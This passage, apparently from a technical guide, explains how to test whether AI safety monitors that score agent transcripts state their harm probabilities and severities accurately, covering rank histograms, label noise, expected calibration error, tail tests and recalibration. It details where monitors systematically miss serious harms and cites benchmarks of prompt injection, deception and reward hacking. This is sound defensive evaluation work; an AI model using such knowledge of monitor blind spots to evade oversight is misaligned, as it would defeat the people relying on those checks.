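In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues describe this problem in weather forecasting using two correlations, r between any two ensemble members and R between a member and the truth. If all the means and variances match, the histogram is flat when r equals R and U-shaped when r is greater than R. They rescaled ten-member forecasts for 90 American weather stations so that every member had the same mean and variance as the observations. All 90 histograms were still U-shaped, because the members were more strongly correlated with one another than with the observations.

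The effect could be large for a monitor. If severities are measured in units of their standard deviation, any two runs have a correlation of 0.95, and each run has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference, then the average variance among the runs is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The mean squared error of the average of many runs is 1 + 0.95 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.35. The runs' standard deviation is therefore only 38% of the root mean squared error.

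Using a better model may not fix this problem. Apollo Research found that larger and newer models varied less when they scored the same session repeatedly. But even the best single model was off by 0.90 points on average, and repeated runs barely reduced the error for most models.

The company can repair the ensemble by using labelled transcripts to measure the monitor's real error and stretching the scores to match. Dirkson and Buehner describe a version of this called member-by-member calibration. It replaces each score x with

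x* = αx̄ + β(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the runs for that transcript, and all scores are measured from the overall mean. The two constants make the scores' variance match that of the references, and make the spread match the error. For nine runs with the correlations above, α is about 0.88 and β about 2.4. The method pulls each transcript's average slightly towards the overall mean and more than doubles the distances between runs. The company should then test the new scores on other labelled transcripts, because the ones used to fit α and β will make the ensemble look better than it is.

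### Several monitors with shared errors

An ensemble of several models should represent uncertainty better than repeated runs of one model, because different models make different mistakes. The Apollo Research study of 16 models shows the size of this improvement. Each session in the study contained one of five kinds of planted failure: exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, and a broader group of safety and security problems.

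A second call to a different model almost always improved the scores more than a second call to the same one. The best single model, GPT-5.5, had an average gap of 0.90 points. Averaging its scores with Claude Opus 4.8's reduced the gap to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. Pairs of cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to measure them, so these gains are upper limits. Still, every winning combination mixed models from different companies.

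Models from the same company often share errors. Apollo subtracted each model's score from the reference severity and measured the correlation of these residuals between models. It reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also ranked the sessions more similarly to each other (correlation 0.93) than any model did to the reference (at most 0.90).

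Residuals are correlated even in a calibrated ensemble, because the same reference appears in all of them. Suppose the reference Y and the scores X₁ and X₂ are exchangeable, each with variance v, and any two have covariance c. Then

Cov(Y − X₁, Y − X₂) = v − c − c + c = v − c

Var(Y − X₁) = 2v − 2c

and the correlation is exactly 1/2. A correlation of 0.78 is well above that, so those two models are more alike than a calibrated ensemble allows. If the residuals are normal and unbiased with correlation ρ, the reference falls outside the range of two scores with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 67% when ρ is 0.5 and 78% when ρ is 0.78. With three models that all have residual correlations of 0.78, it is 68% instead of 50%. A large ensemble of such models would behave like one with 53% of the correct width.

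Apollo's reference severities complicate the comparison because a pipeline of language models produced them. If the pipeline alone misjudges a session, its error enters every model's residual and raises the correlations. If the models it is grading make the same error, the error cancels out of their residuals and goes unnoticed. In a rank histogram, shared errors make the reference look more like another monitor score and flatten the histogram. A company that uses model-made references should have people independently grade a random sample of the same transcripts and check whether the histogram's shape changes.

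If each monitor gives a full distribution, the company can average the distributions instead of the scores. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the average is never more overconfident than its most overconfident component, as measured by the variance of the PIT values. The PIT of the averaged distribution is the average of the separate PITs, and an average can't vary more than its most variable part. Averaging helps less when the monitors make similar mistakes. The half-width forecast in the previous section had PIT values with a standard deviation of 0.38, against 0.29 for a calibrated forecast. Averaging two such forecasts whose PIT values have a correlation of 0.78 reduces the standard deviation only to 0.36.

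Averaging components that are already calibrated but differ from one another makes the combined distribution too wide, so the company needs to test that distribution again.

### Ties and clumped scores

Language models use rating scales unevenly, and their score distributions become narrower when they are asked to explain a score before giving it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of the score-token probabilities when models graded pairs of responses on a nine-point scale. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions was about 0.8 points when it gave only a score and 0.3 when it wrote a short explanation first. Its accuracy at identifying the better response barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.4%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, explaining first reduced the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.5 points,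 and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Both models became more certain without becoming more accurate, which can make their distributions too narrow.

Ties were common too. When the models gave no explanation, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%. But when Wang and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, and rounded the result to a whole number, ties made up 16% of pairs on the nine-point scale and only 3% on the 99-point scale.

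Some models use very little of the rating scale. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 configurations of model graders with people who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly constant scores, and when workers rated two responses differently, it did so only 5.1% of the time. The workers rated 61.1% of responses acceptable (at least 7 out of 9), while the graders' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than the workers' because its scores were bunched near the threshold.

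Clumping affects a rank histogram in two opposite ways. Suppose a monitor's nine runs on each transcript all give the same whole number, which equals the reference in 60% of transcripts, is too low in 20% and is too high in 20%. Random tie-breaking spreads the 60% evenly over the ten ranks, 6% in each, and the errors add 20% to each outer rank, bringing it to 26%. The resulting U shape correctly shows that the score distributions are too narrow, because identical runs imply no uncertainty even though the scores are wrong in 40% of transcripts.

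Ties can also hide a U shape. Most transcripts in ordinary traffic are harmless, so suppose that the reference and all nine runs are 1 in 450 of 500 transcripts. Tie-breaking puts about 45 of these in each rank. If the other 50 transcripts put 10 references in each outer rank instead of 5, the full histogram has 110 references in the two outer ranks, where a calibrated one would have 100. That excess is barely more than one standard deviation. The company can drop every transcript in which all ten values are equal. This rule treats the reference exactly like the runs, so it preserves exchangeability. Among the remaining 50 transcripts, the outer ranks hold 20 references instead of 10, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations.

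The monitor's scores and the reference grades also need the same set of possible values. If three reviewers' grades average 4.33 and all nine monitor runs give 4, the reference ranks above every run, even though it rounds to 4. The company can round the reference or use probability-weighted averages for the monitor's scores. It should also remove default scores for unreadable answers, such as the 5 that Storf and colleagues used.

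### Errors and disagreement in the labels

Noisy labels can make a calibrated monitor look overconfident. Suppose a monitor correctly describes the true severity with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1. If a reviewer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of everything else, the reviewer's grades vary around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The monitor's 90% interval then appears to miss 24% of the time instead of 10%. Averaging the grades of three such reviewers with independent errors would reduce that to 15%.

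In a histogram of 500 transcripts with nine runs each, one such reviewer would put about 83 references in each outer rank instead of 50. The chi-squared statistic would average well over 50, so the company would confidently reject a monitor that had no fault.

The company can measure reviewer noise by having two people grade the same transcripts independently. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of one reviewer's errors is half the average squared difference between their grades. Dirkson and Buehner give the standard correction, which subtracts this variance from the mean squared error before comparing the result with the spread of the scores.

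The correction could overturn the worked example in the previous section, where an ensemble that fitted the outer counts would have a mean squared error of 1.04 instead of 0.40. If the reference errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, subtracting their variance of 0.64 would bring the error down to exactly 0.40, so they could produce the whole U shape. To correct the histogram, the company can add random errors of the same size to every score before ranking, so that scores and references are equally noisy.

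Subtracting all disagreement between reviewers as noise can be a mistake, though. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or find several answers reasonable and have to pick one. In a test of five commercial models rating toxic comments, common validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by accounting for this ambiguity.

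Suppose half of the company's reviewers consistently grade a type of transcript 5 and the other half grade it 8, because the instructions don't specify whether an attempted deletion counts as a deletion. If the monitor is supposed to predict a randomly chosen reviewer's grade, its distribution should include both grades, and a U-shaped histogram correctly indicates that the distribution is too narrow. If the company wants a single agreed severity, it has to clarify the instructions first. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers mark every grade they consider reasonable, which helps distinguish ambiguity from error.

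Lyu and Thompson point out that independent errors that average zero don't create an average bias. They had only one worker's rating per response, but independent, zero-average noise in those ratings couldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.23 points lower than workers on average. Symmetric noise raises both ends of a rank histogram, while a bias tilts it. This distinction is less clear near the limits of a scale, because a reviewer can only err upwards on a transcript whose true severity is 1.

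### Transcripts that resemble one another

Even when the reference is exchangeable with the scores, related transcripts can make a histogram look wrong. If an agent attempts the same task 20 times and the monitor underrates its behaviour each time, the histogram contains the same mistake 20 times. Marzban and colleagues simulated a reliable forecast whose successive values were correlated, and one histogram of 1,000 cases sloped so steeply that a reader would have assumed the forecast was biased. The slope disappeared across 20 repetitions of the simulation.

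To show how much a histogram varies by chance, they resampled whole seasons of weather data instead of single days. A company can similarly resample whole tasks or projects. As a rough guide, suppose transcripts come in groups of ten, and outer ranks have a correlation of 0.3 between references in the same group. The variance of the outer-rank count is then multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. In the worked example, the 200 references in the outer ranks would be about 6 standard deviations above the expected 100 instead of 11. That is still strong evidence, but a smaller excess might not be.

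### Errors that cancel

A flat histogram can hide opposite errors. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* contains a well-known example by Hamill, which mixes forecasts from three situations, one where they are too high, one where they are too low, and one where they are too wide. The first two fill the outer ranks and the third fills the middle, so the combined histogram is nearly flat.

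The same thing could happen to a monitor that handles three types of task. Suppose true severities have a standard deviation of 1. The monitor's forecasts are centred 0.5 too low for database work and 0.5 too high for web development. For testing tasks, they are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 1.3. If the three types are equally common, each tenth of the PIT scale contains between 9.7% and 10.2% of the transcripts, and a sample of 500 would almost never reveal a fault. But severities in database work exceed the monitor's one-in-a-thousand point nearly five times as often as they should.

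Dirkson and Buehner found that errors can also cancel without separate groups. They simulated 100,000 forecasts, each with 50 ensemble members, and gave the members the wrong overall variance, which is how much a member varies from one forecast to the next rather than how much members differ within one forecast. The histograms were flat both when this variance was four times the correct value and when it was 60% of the correct value.

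The arithmetic shows why. With no average bias and many members, the spread and error are

variance among members = σₓ² − Cov(X₁, X₂)

mean squared error = σᵧ² + Cov(X₁, X₂) − 2 Cov(X₁, Y)

where σₓ² is the overall variance of each member and σᵧ² that of the truth. An ensemble can make these equal by having one error in its overall variance and another, half as large, in its covariances. If everything is normally distributed, the rank histogram is then flat as well. The table below sets the variance of the reference to 1.

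| Scores | Overall variance | Correlation between runs | Correlation with reference | Variance among runs | Squared error | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Flat |
| Compressed | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Flat |
| Exaggerated | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Flat |
| Exaggerated, with more similar runs | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 1.0 | U-shaped |

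Compressed scores are the most worrying case for a monitor because the worst transcripts score too low. Suppose true severities average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the monitor's scores match the second row. Transcripts whose runs average 6.1 then have a true severity of about 7.0, and those whose runs average 1.9 have a true severity of about 1.0. With nine runs per transcript, the reference would exceed all nine scores in about two-thirds of the transcripts that average 6.1, even though the histogram across all transcripts is flat. A company that flags anything scoring 7 or higher would fail to flag most of these transcripts.

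Real monitors compress their scores. Apollo Research observed that models can overrate minor failures and underrate serious ones, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently underrated moderate and severe violations. In Lyu and Thompson's data, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings had 83% of the workers' standard deviation, or 69% of their variance. Any of these models might also have a flat histogram, depending on the correlations between its runs, which neither study reports.

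The last row of the table shows the opposite danger. Every score is twice as far from the overall mean as it should be, but the histogram is U-shaped, so an analyst would normally conclude that the runs are too close together and spread them out. Halving each score's distance from the mean fixes the fault and reduces the variance among the runs from 0.4 to 0.1. Dirkson and Buehner showed that spreading the runs out also flattens the histogram but makes the excess variance worse.

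These errors occur in real forecasts as well as in simulations. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational weather ensemble. After they removed the average bias, the histogram for the southeastern United States was roughly flat, but the forecasts still varied too much overall and predicted unusually high temperatures too often.

They propose replacing the usual checks with three statistics:

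- the difference in means, μₓ − μᵧ
- the difference in overall variances, σₓ² − σᵧ²
- the difference in correlations, r − R

All three statistics should be zero. For compressed scores, the second is −0.4 and the third is −0.07, so the fault is easy to see. In the last row of the table, only the variance is wrong, so the company only needs to rescale the scores. If the labels are noisy, the company should first subtract the noise variance from σᵧ², and make the same correction when it calculates R. Because the statistics use only means, variances and correlations, they can all be zero even when the predicted probability of a rare catastrophe is far too low.

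Marzban and colleagues recommend a plot that gives more information about extremes by comparing the quantiles of one run's scores with the same quantiles of the references. For example, if 1% of references are 9 or higher but the top 1% of scores begins at 7, the plot shows a gap of −2. A gap that grows steadily across the scale means the scores are compressed or exaggerated, and a bend at the end means the tail has the wrong shape. The plot can't replace the rank histogram, because matching quantiles would still match perfectly if someone shuffled the scores among the transcripts at random.

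### Splitting the histogram

Drawing a separate histogram for each group of transcripts, called stratification, can expose errors that cancel in the full set. In the example with three types of task, the company's sample of 500 would include about 167 database transcripts. The top tenth of the PIT scale would contain about 36 of them instead of the expected 17, an excess of 5 standard deviations.

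Grouping scores by task type and failure type is a sensible start. Apollo Research found that a model's average gap from the reference could differ by up to 0.9 points between failure types. Almost every model graded unwanted deletions more accurately than other failures, and most did worst on ignored instructions. A histogram that pools these failures could average a serious scoring fault with a minor one.

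The company must not group transcripts by their reference severity, for example by looking only at the harmful ones. Consider a calibrated monitor whose nine scores are independent draws from the overall distribution of severities, with no information about the individual transcript. Among the 10% of transcripts with the highest references, the reference would exceed all nine scores 65% of the time. The monitor would seem to underrate harm badly, but only because the company had selected transcripts with high references.

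Grouping by the monitor's own scores is safer and can reveal compression. If the scores are compressed, too many references fall in the high ranks when the scores are high and in the low ranks when they are low. Dirkson and Buehner cite earlier weather research that exposed the fault immediately by splitting forecasts according to how extreme their average was. But selection still causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the company picks transcripts whose nine runs have a high average, some of those averages are high by luck, so the references will tend to be lower even if the monitor is calibrated.

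The company can avoid this by adding a tenth run, used only to sort transcripts into groups, and ranking the reference among the other nine. If the reference and all ten runs are exchangeable, the reference and the other nine runs remain exchangeable within each group, so every group's histogram should be flat.

Each extra group leaves fewer transcripts per histogram and adds another chance of a false positive. With 500 transcripts split evenly into five groups, the company has 100 per histogram. If the monitor were calibrated, testing each group at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. Testing each group at the 1% level keeps that rate below 5%, but the tests would usually miss an ensemble with 80% of the correct width.

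## Checking stated probabilities of harm close to 0 and 1

When a monitor states a harm probability and reviewers give yes/no labels, the company can check the probabilities without ranks. It takes the transcripts that received roughly the same probability and checks what share of them were harmful. A reliability diagram shows this comparison across the whole scale. The company sorts labelled transcripts into bins by stated probability and plots one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that were harmful on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident monitor's points lie above the diagonal near 0, where harm is more common than stated, and below it near 1, where harm is less common than stated.

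Many papers plot the monitor's confidence in its verdict, rather than its stated probability of harm, against the share of verdicts that were correct. A harm probability of 0.001 becomes a confidence of 0.999 that the transcript is benign, and a harm probability of 0.999 becomes a confidence of 0.999 that it is harmful. Both go in the same bin, which mixes missed harms with false alarms, and a safety team usually wants to see those separately.

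The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n of the N transcripts, with an average stated probability of s and an observed frequency of o, then

ECE = Σ (n/N) |o − s|

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose 800 transcripts have a stated probability of 0.05 and 7% are harmful, 150 have 0.4 and 50% are harmful, and 50 have 0.9 and 80% are harmful. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.036.

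### Why ECE hides the tails

Suppose a monitor gives a probability of 0.0001 to transcripts of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It understates the risk tenfold, but its expected calibration error (ECE) would be only 0.0009 even if every transcript received that score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, treat an ECE above 0.1 as poor.

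In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove that a low ECE does not limit how confident a monitor can be in a wrong verdict. They take any set of N verdicts with at least one error, set one error aside, and choose confidences for the rest so that the average confidence in each bin matches the accuracy. They can then give the remaining wrong verdict a confidence as close to 1 as they like, because one verdict adds at most 1/N to the ECE. With 10,000 transcripts, the ECE stays below 0.0001 even if the monitor was 99.9999% sure that a catastrophic action was harmless.

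Analysts often group probabilities into ten bins of equal width, which can hide errors near 0. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.1, so if harm is rare, nearly all transcripts fall in it, and understated risks at 0.0001 can cancel overstated ones at 0.05. Bins on a logarithmic scale, each covering a factor of ten, keep these scores separate. The table below shows what the company might find after reviewers label 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

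| Stated probability | Transcripts | Average stated | Expected harms | Harms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.0004 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 900 | 0.003 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 80 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Above 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4 |

With equal-width bins, the first four rows would merge into a single point with a stated probability of 0.0007 and an observed frequency of 0.0011. That point would sit almost exactly on the diagonal and add 0.0004 to the ECE. In the second row, which contains half of all transcripts and almost half of the harmful ones, the logarithmic bins show that harm is 3.5 times as common as stated. Both axes of the diagram should be logarithmic too. A bin with no harms has no position on a logarithmic axis, so the company can plot an upper limit for it instead.

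### Counting expected harms

The stated probabilities in a bin add up to the number of harmful transcripts the bin should contain. In the second row, 5,000 transcripts with an average of 0.0004 should include 2. If the transcripts are independent and the probabilities are small, the number of harms approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding 7 or more is

1 − e⁻² (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5! + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

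Because the company tested five bins, it should multiply this p-value by five, which gives 0.023. That is still fairly strong evidence that the monitor is overconfident in this range, but the size of the error is uncertain. Given 7 harms, a 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from 2.8 to 14.4, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.2 times the stated one.

The test can miss substantial errors. With 2 harms expected, the company needs to find at least 6 to reject the monitor's probabilities at the 5% level. The test would reject them only 21% of the time if harm were twice as common as stated, and 93% of the time if harm were five times as common.

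Finding no harms is also weak evidence. If reviewers find none in n transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For the 4,000 transcripts in the first row, that limit is 0.00075, which is 25 times the stated average. To confirm a rate below 0.0001, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 transcripts without finding any harms, and the monitor would never have flagged most of those transcripts.

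The same test works near 1, where the company adds up the probabilities that the transcripts are benign. If 1,000 transcripts have an average harm probability of 0.998, about 2 should be benign. A stated probability of exactly 0 or 1 doesn't need this test, since a single counterexample refutes it.

Labelling errors can easily look like a tail fault. If reviewers wrongly mark one benign transcript in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about 5 false harms to the second row, enough to explain the entire excess. Before concluding that the monitor is at fault, the company should have a different reviewer check each of the 7 transcripts, and should also check whether the transcripts show separate incidents. If one agent repeated the same mistake in five of them, the Poisson calculation greatly overstates the evidence.

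### Overconfidence in guard models

In the main early study of calibration in guard models, Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

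Calibration also varied widely between datasets. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.4% for WildGuard on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. WildGuard still classified jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) very well, but its ECE on them was 34.9%. On responses to such attacks, its ECE ranged from 9% to 37% depending on which model wrote the responses. A company can't assume that a guard's published calibration will apply to its own agents.

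General-purpose models have the same fault. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of them on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Their confidence averaged 94% and their accuracy 74%. Four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average. All six general-purpose models had a lower ECE when they rated their confidence in words from 1 to 10 than when token probabilities were used. But a ten-point scale can't express the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001, so these ratings are of little use in the tail.

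OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest ECE of the six models, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Hu therefore also calculated ECE separately for each class and got 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. These figures show where the model errs, but they don't measure calibration. Selecting items by their true label makes even a well-calibrated monitor look miscalibrated, as it does with rank histograms. If a monitor gives a harm probability of 0.2 to 100 items and 20 are harmful, its ECE is zero overall but 0.8 on the harmful items.

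### A monitor calibrated only on average

A monitor can also pass a calibration check on pooled data and fail it on every part of that data. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. The test set consists of 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection and reward hacking.

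On the 31 benchmarks that allowed a standard yes/no question, Jev's pooled ECE was 0.047, but the median ECE within individual benchmarks was 0.168.

Part of the observed ECE is due to chance, because a small bin rarely contains exactly the expected share of failures and ECE counts every deviation as an error. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by keeping Jev's probabilities and drawing random labels according to them 1,000 times. The median ECE in these simulations was 0.074, so chance accounts for almost half of the observed figure. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the real ECE was above the 95th percentile of the simulations.

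The rest comes mostly from a base-rate mismatch. Jev ranked items well within most benchmarks, but its average probability typically differed from the actual share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. The mismatch was largest for social bias, where about 90% of items were failures but Jev's average probability was 35%. Jev's probabilities were too low on some benchmarks and too high on others, so pooling the benchmarks cancelled much of the error.

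The same thing can happen in the tail. Suppose a monitor assigns a 0.001 probability of harm to each of 10,000 web development transcripts and 10,000 database transcripts. Reviewers find 1 harm in the first group and 19 in the second. The total of 20 matches the monitor's prediction, but each group should have about 10, and a count of 19 or more would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time. The company should run the expected-count test for each type of task as well as for all traffic.

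A high ECE doesn't show that a monitor is overconfident, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. Guo and colleagues checked direction with a logistic regression:

log(actual odds) = a + b × log(stated odds)

A calibrated monitor has a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. For Jev's yes/no answers, the median slope within benchmarks was 1.58, so the probabilities were too close to the middle. When Jev could also answer "undetermined", the median slope was 0.65, so they were too extreme.

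ECE can be lower for the more overconfident of two monitors. On 1,360 human-labelled responses to harmful requests, a scorer that used GPT-4o-mini had an ECE of 0.045, compared with 0.062 for Jev, but its slope was 0.34, compared with 1.20 for Jev. If a monitor has a slope of 0.34 and a = 0, almost 9% of the cases to which it gives a 0.001 probability of harm are actually harmful.

### Confident disagreements and faulty labels

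When a monitor's near-certain score conflicts with the label, the label may be wrong. Guo and colleagues read 311 items where Jev disagreed with the benchmark's label. Where there were many disagreements, they concentrated on the most confident ones. They judged that Jev was wrong on only 25% of the items they read. The rest had faulty labels or were borderline, apart from a few that they left unclassified.

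One benchmark was meant to count a response as a failure if the model obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in its input, but the scoring rule also required the model to carry out that instruction correctly. As a result, 83 of the 89 responses labelled as safe had obeyed the attacker but got the answer wrong. Jev's AUROC was 0.23 with the original labels, much worse than guessing, and 0.975 with corrected ones.

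Another benchmark tested whether a model drops its criticism when a user claims to have written the argument under review. Half of the 30 responses labelled as failures named a flaw in their first sentence. Jev had given these responses a failure probability of 0.03 to 0.07, so a tail test using the original labels would have counted them as serious misses.

The 25% figure may be unreliable because a single reader classified each item and more than a quarter of the items came from the benchmark with the faulty scoring rule. Without that benchmark and one set of human-labelled items, Jev was wrong in 35% of cases. Faulty labels don't explain all of Jev's miscalibration, since its ECE was higher than expected by chance on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels.

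Correcting labels only where they disagree with the monitor would bias the test in the monitor's favour, because reviewers would never recheck labels that share the monitor's mistakes. A company that audits disagreements should also have reviewers recheck a random sample of cases where the monitor and the label agree, without showing them either verdict.

### Recalibration and its limits

Once the company knows the probabilities are wrong, it can try to correct them. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T fitted to labelled data. A T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5 but leaves their order unchanged. Hu's six models needed values of T from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

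Half of Hu's items were harmful, and temperature scaling can't correct for a different base rate because it always leaves 0.5 unchanged. With T = 9, a stated probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.26. This may be reasonable in a balanced test set, but it would be far too high in traffic where one transcript in 1,000 is harmful.

Prior-shift correction, the Bayes' rule adjustment from the first section, can. For a change in base rate from π₀ to π₁,

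new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Changing the base rate from one half to one in 1,000 lowers the 26% to about 0.0004, so the two corrections together raise the original 0.0001 about fourfold.

The company still has to know the new base rate. Guo and colleagues tried a standard method of estimating it without labels, which adjusts all the probabilities to a guessed rate, takes their average as the next guess and repeats. This made Jev's decisions worse, lowering the median F1 score (which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct) from 0.71 to 0.69 or 0.57, depending on the starting guess. Choosing a new threshold with ten labelled items raised the score to 0.79, but slightly hurt performance on the benchmarks with validated labels. A company where harms are rare can't copy that approach, because ten random transcripts would include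 a harmful one only about 1% of the time.

The correction also fails if the kinds of harm in the transcripts change. Suppose the company's 10,000 transcripts would normally contain 10 harms, 2 of them among the 5,000 with stated probabilities around 0.0004. A new kind of sabotage then adds 10 more, and the monitor gives all of them a probability of about 0.0004. The overall base rate has doubled, so the correction doubles the expected count in that bin from 2 to 4, but the actual count is 12.

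Any smooth correction can fail at the extremes. If 1 transcript in 2,000 contains harm that leaves no visible trace, the true probability of harm never falls below 1 in 2,000, whatever the monitor states. Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns a stated probability of 1 in 100 million into 1 in 10,000, which is still at least five times too low. Most labelled harms have higher stated probabilities, so fitting T to them gives little information about this floor.

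Liu and colleagues had mixed results with real guards. They chose each guard's temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others, which usually improved calibration slightly on responses but raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which divides a guard's probabilities by the ones it gives to an empty input. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplied its odds of harm by about 200, which would raise a 1% probability of harm to 67%. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset for testing moderation.

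More flexible methods can distort probabilities in the tail the most. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a rising series of steps, each equal to the observed frequency in part of the labelled data. If the 3,000 lowest-scoring transcripts contain no harms, it gives them all a probability of exactly 0. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tried it on classifiers for 15 ordinary datasets, none of them about AI safety. By their own measure, there was strong evidence of overconfidence in 10 of the 15 after isotonic regression, compared with 2 before it and none after Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept. If the company uses isotonic regression, it can replace each step's frequency of k harms in n transcripts with (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives about 0.0003 instead of 0 for those 3,000 transcripts.

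### The Calibrated Size Ratio

The measure that Martin-Maroto and colleagues used is their proposed alternative to ECE, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR). It gives each wrong verdict a weight that grows with the monitor's confidence c:

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/(1 − c), summed over the wrong verdicts

A calibrated monitor is wrong in a share 1 − c of its verdicts at confidence c, so each verdict contributes 1/N on average and the CSR is about 1. A CSR of 10 means that the errors are what a calibrated monitor would produce in a dataset ten times as large. For a calibrated monitor, the standard deviation is

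σ = (1/N) √[Σ c/(1 − c)], summed over all verdicts

and the authors convert the excess, (CSR − 1)/σ, into a "risk probability" with the normal distribution. Despite its name, this is one minus a p-value. It doesn't give the probability that the monitor is overconfident.

The CSR corrects the main fault of ECE because it measures errors relative to the monitor's stated risk. For the 5,000 transcripts with an average probability of 0.0004, the ratio of observed to expected harms is 7/2, so the CSR is 3.5. However, the normal approximation is poor at such small counts. With σ = 0.71, the excess is 3.5 standard deviations, and the approximation gives a p-value of 0.0002. The Poisson calculation gave 0.0045, more than 20 times as large. In simulations with calibrated confidences and 100 verdicts, the CSR was more than three standard deviations too high in 0.7% of trials, while a normal distribution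 predicts 0.13%.

The CSR does not detect the fault when applied to all 10,000 transcripts in the table. Its value is about 1.8, but with a σ of 1.2, the excess is only 0.7 standard deviations. Most of that variation comes from the 4,000 transcripts with the lowest probabilities, where a single harm would raise the CSR by 3.3. The measure becomes noisier as a monitor's probabilities become more extreme. In simulations of one type of overconfidence, the CSR exceeded three standard deviations in only 30% of trials when confidences clustered near both ends of the scale. Many guards' scores also lie near those ends.

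The CSR is a useful addition to ECE in a published evaluation because it can reveal a few errors made with extreme confidence. For its own monitoring, the company would learn more from expected counts in logarithmic bins. They separate missed harms from false alarms, which the CSR adds together, and they show which range of probabilities is wrong.

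## Coverage tests: how often the reference score falls outside the stated interval

Some monitors output a severity range instead of a probability of harm. If the company's monitor gives each transcript a 90% interval, such as "between 3 and 6", about 10% of reference severities should fall outside their intervals. A coverage test counts these exceptions in a labelled sample and compares the count with the expected number. The test requires only one interval per transcript, and the intervals can have different widths. If the monitor gives score-token probabilities, the company can make an interval by cutting off up to 5% of the probability at each end.

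### Kupiec's test

Banks have used coverage tests since the 1990s. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss that it should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%, so a bank that exceeds it more often is understating its risk. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test for the number of exceptions. With x exceptions in n cases, a promised rate of p and an observed rate of p̂ = x/n, the statistic is

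LR = 2 [x ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

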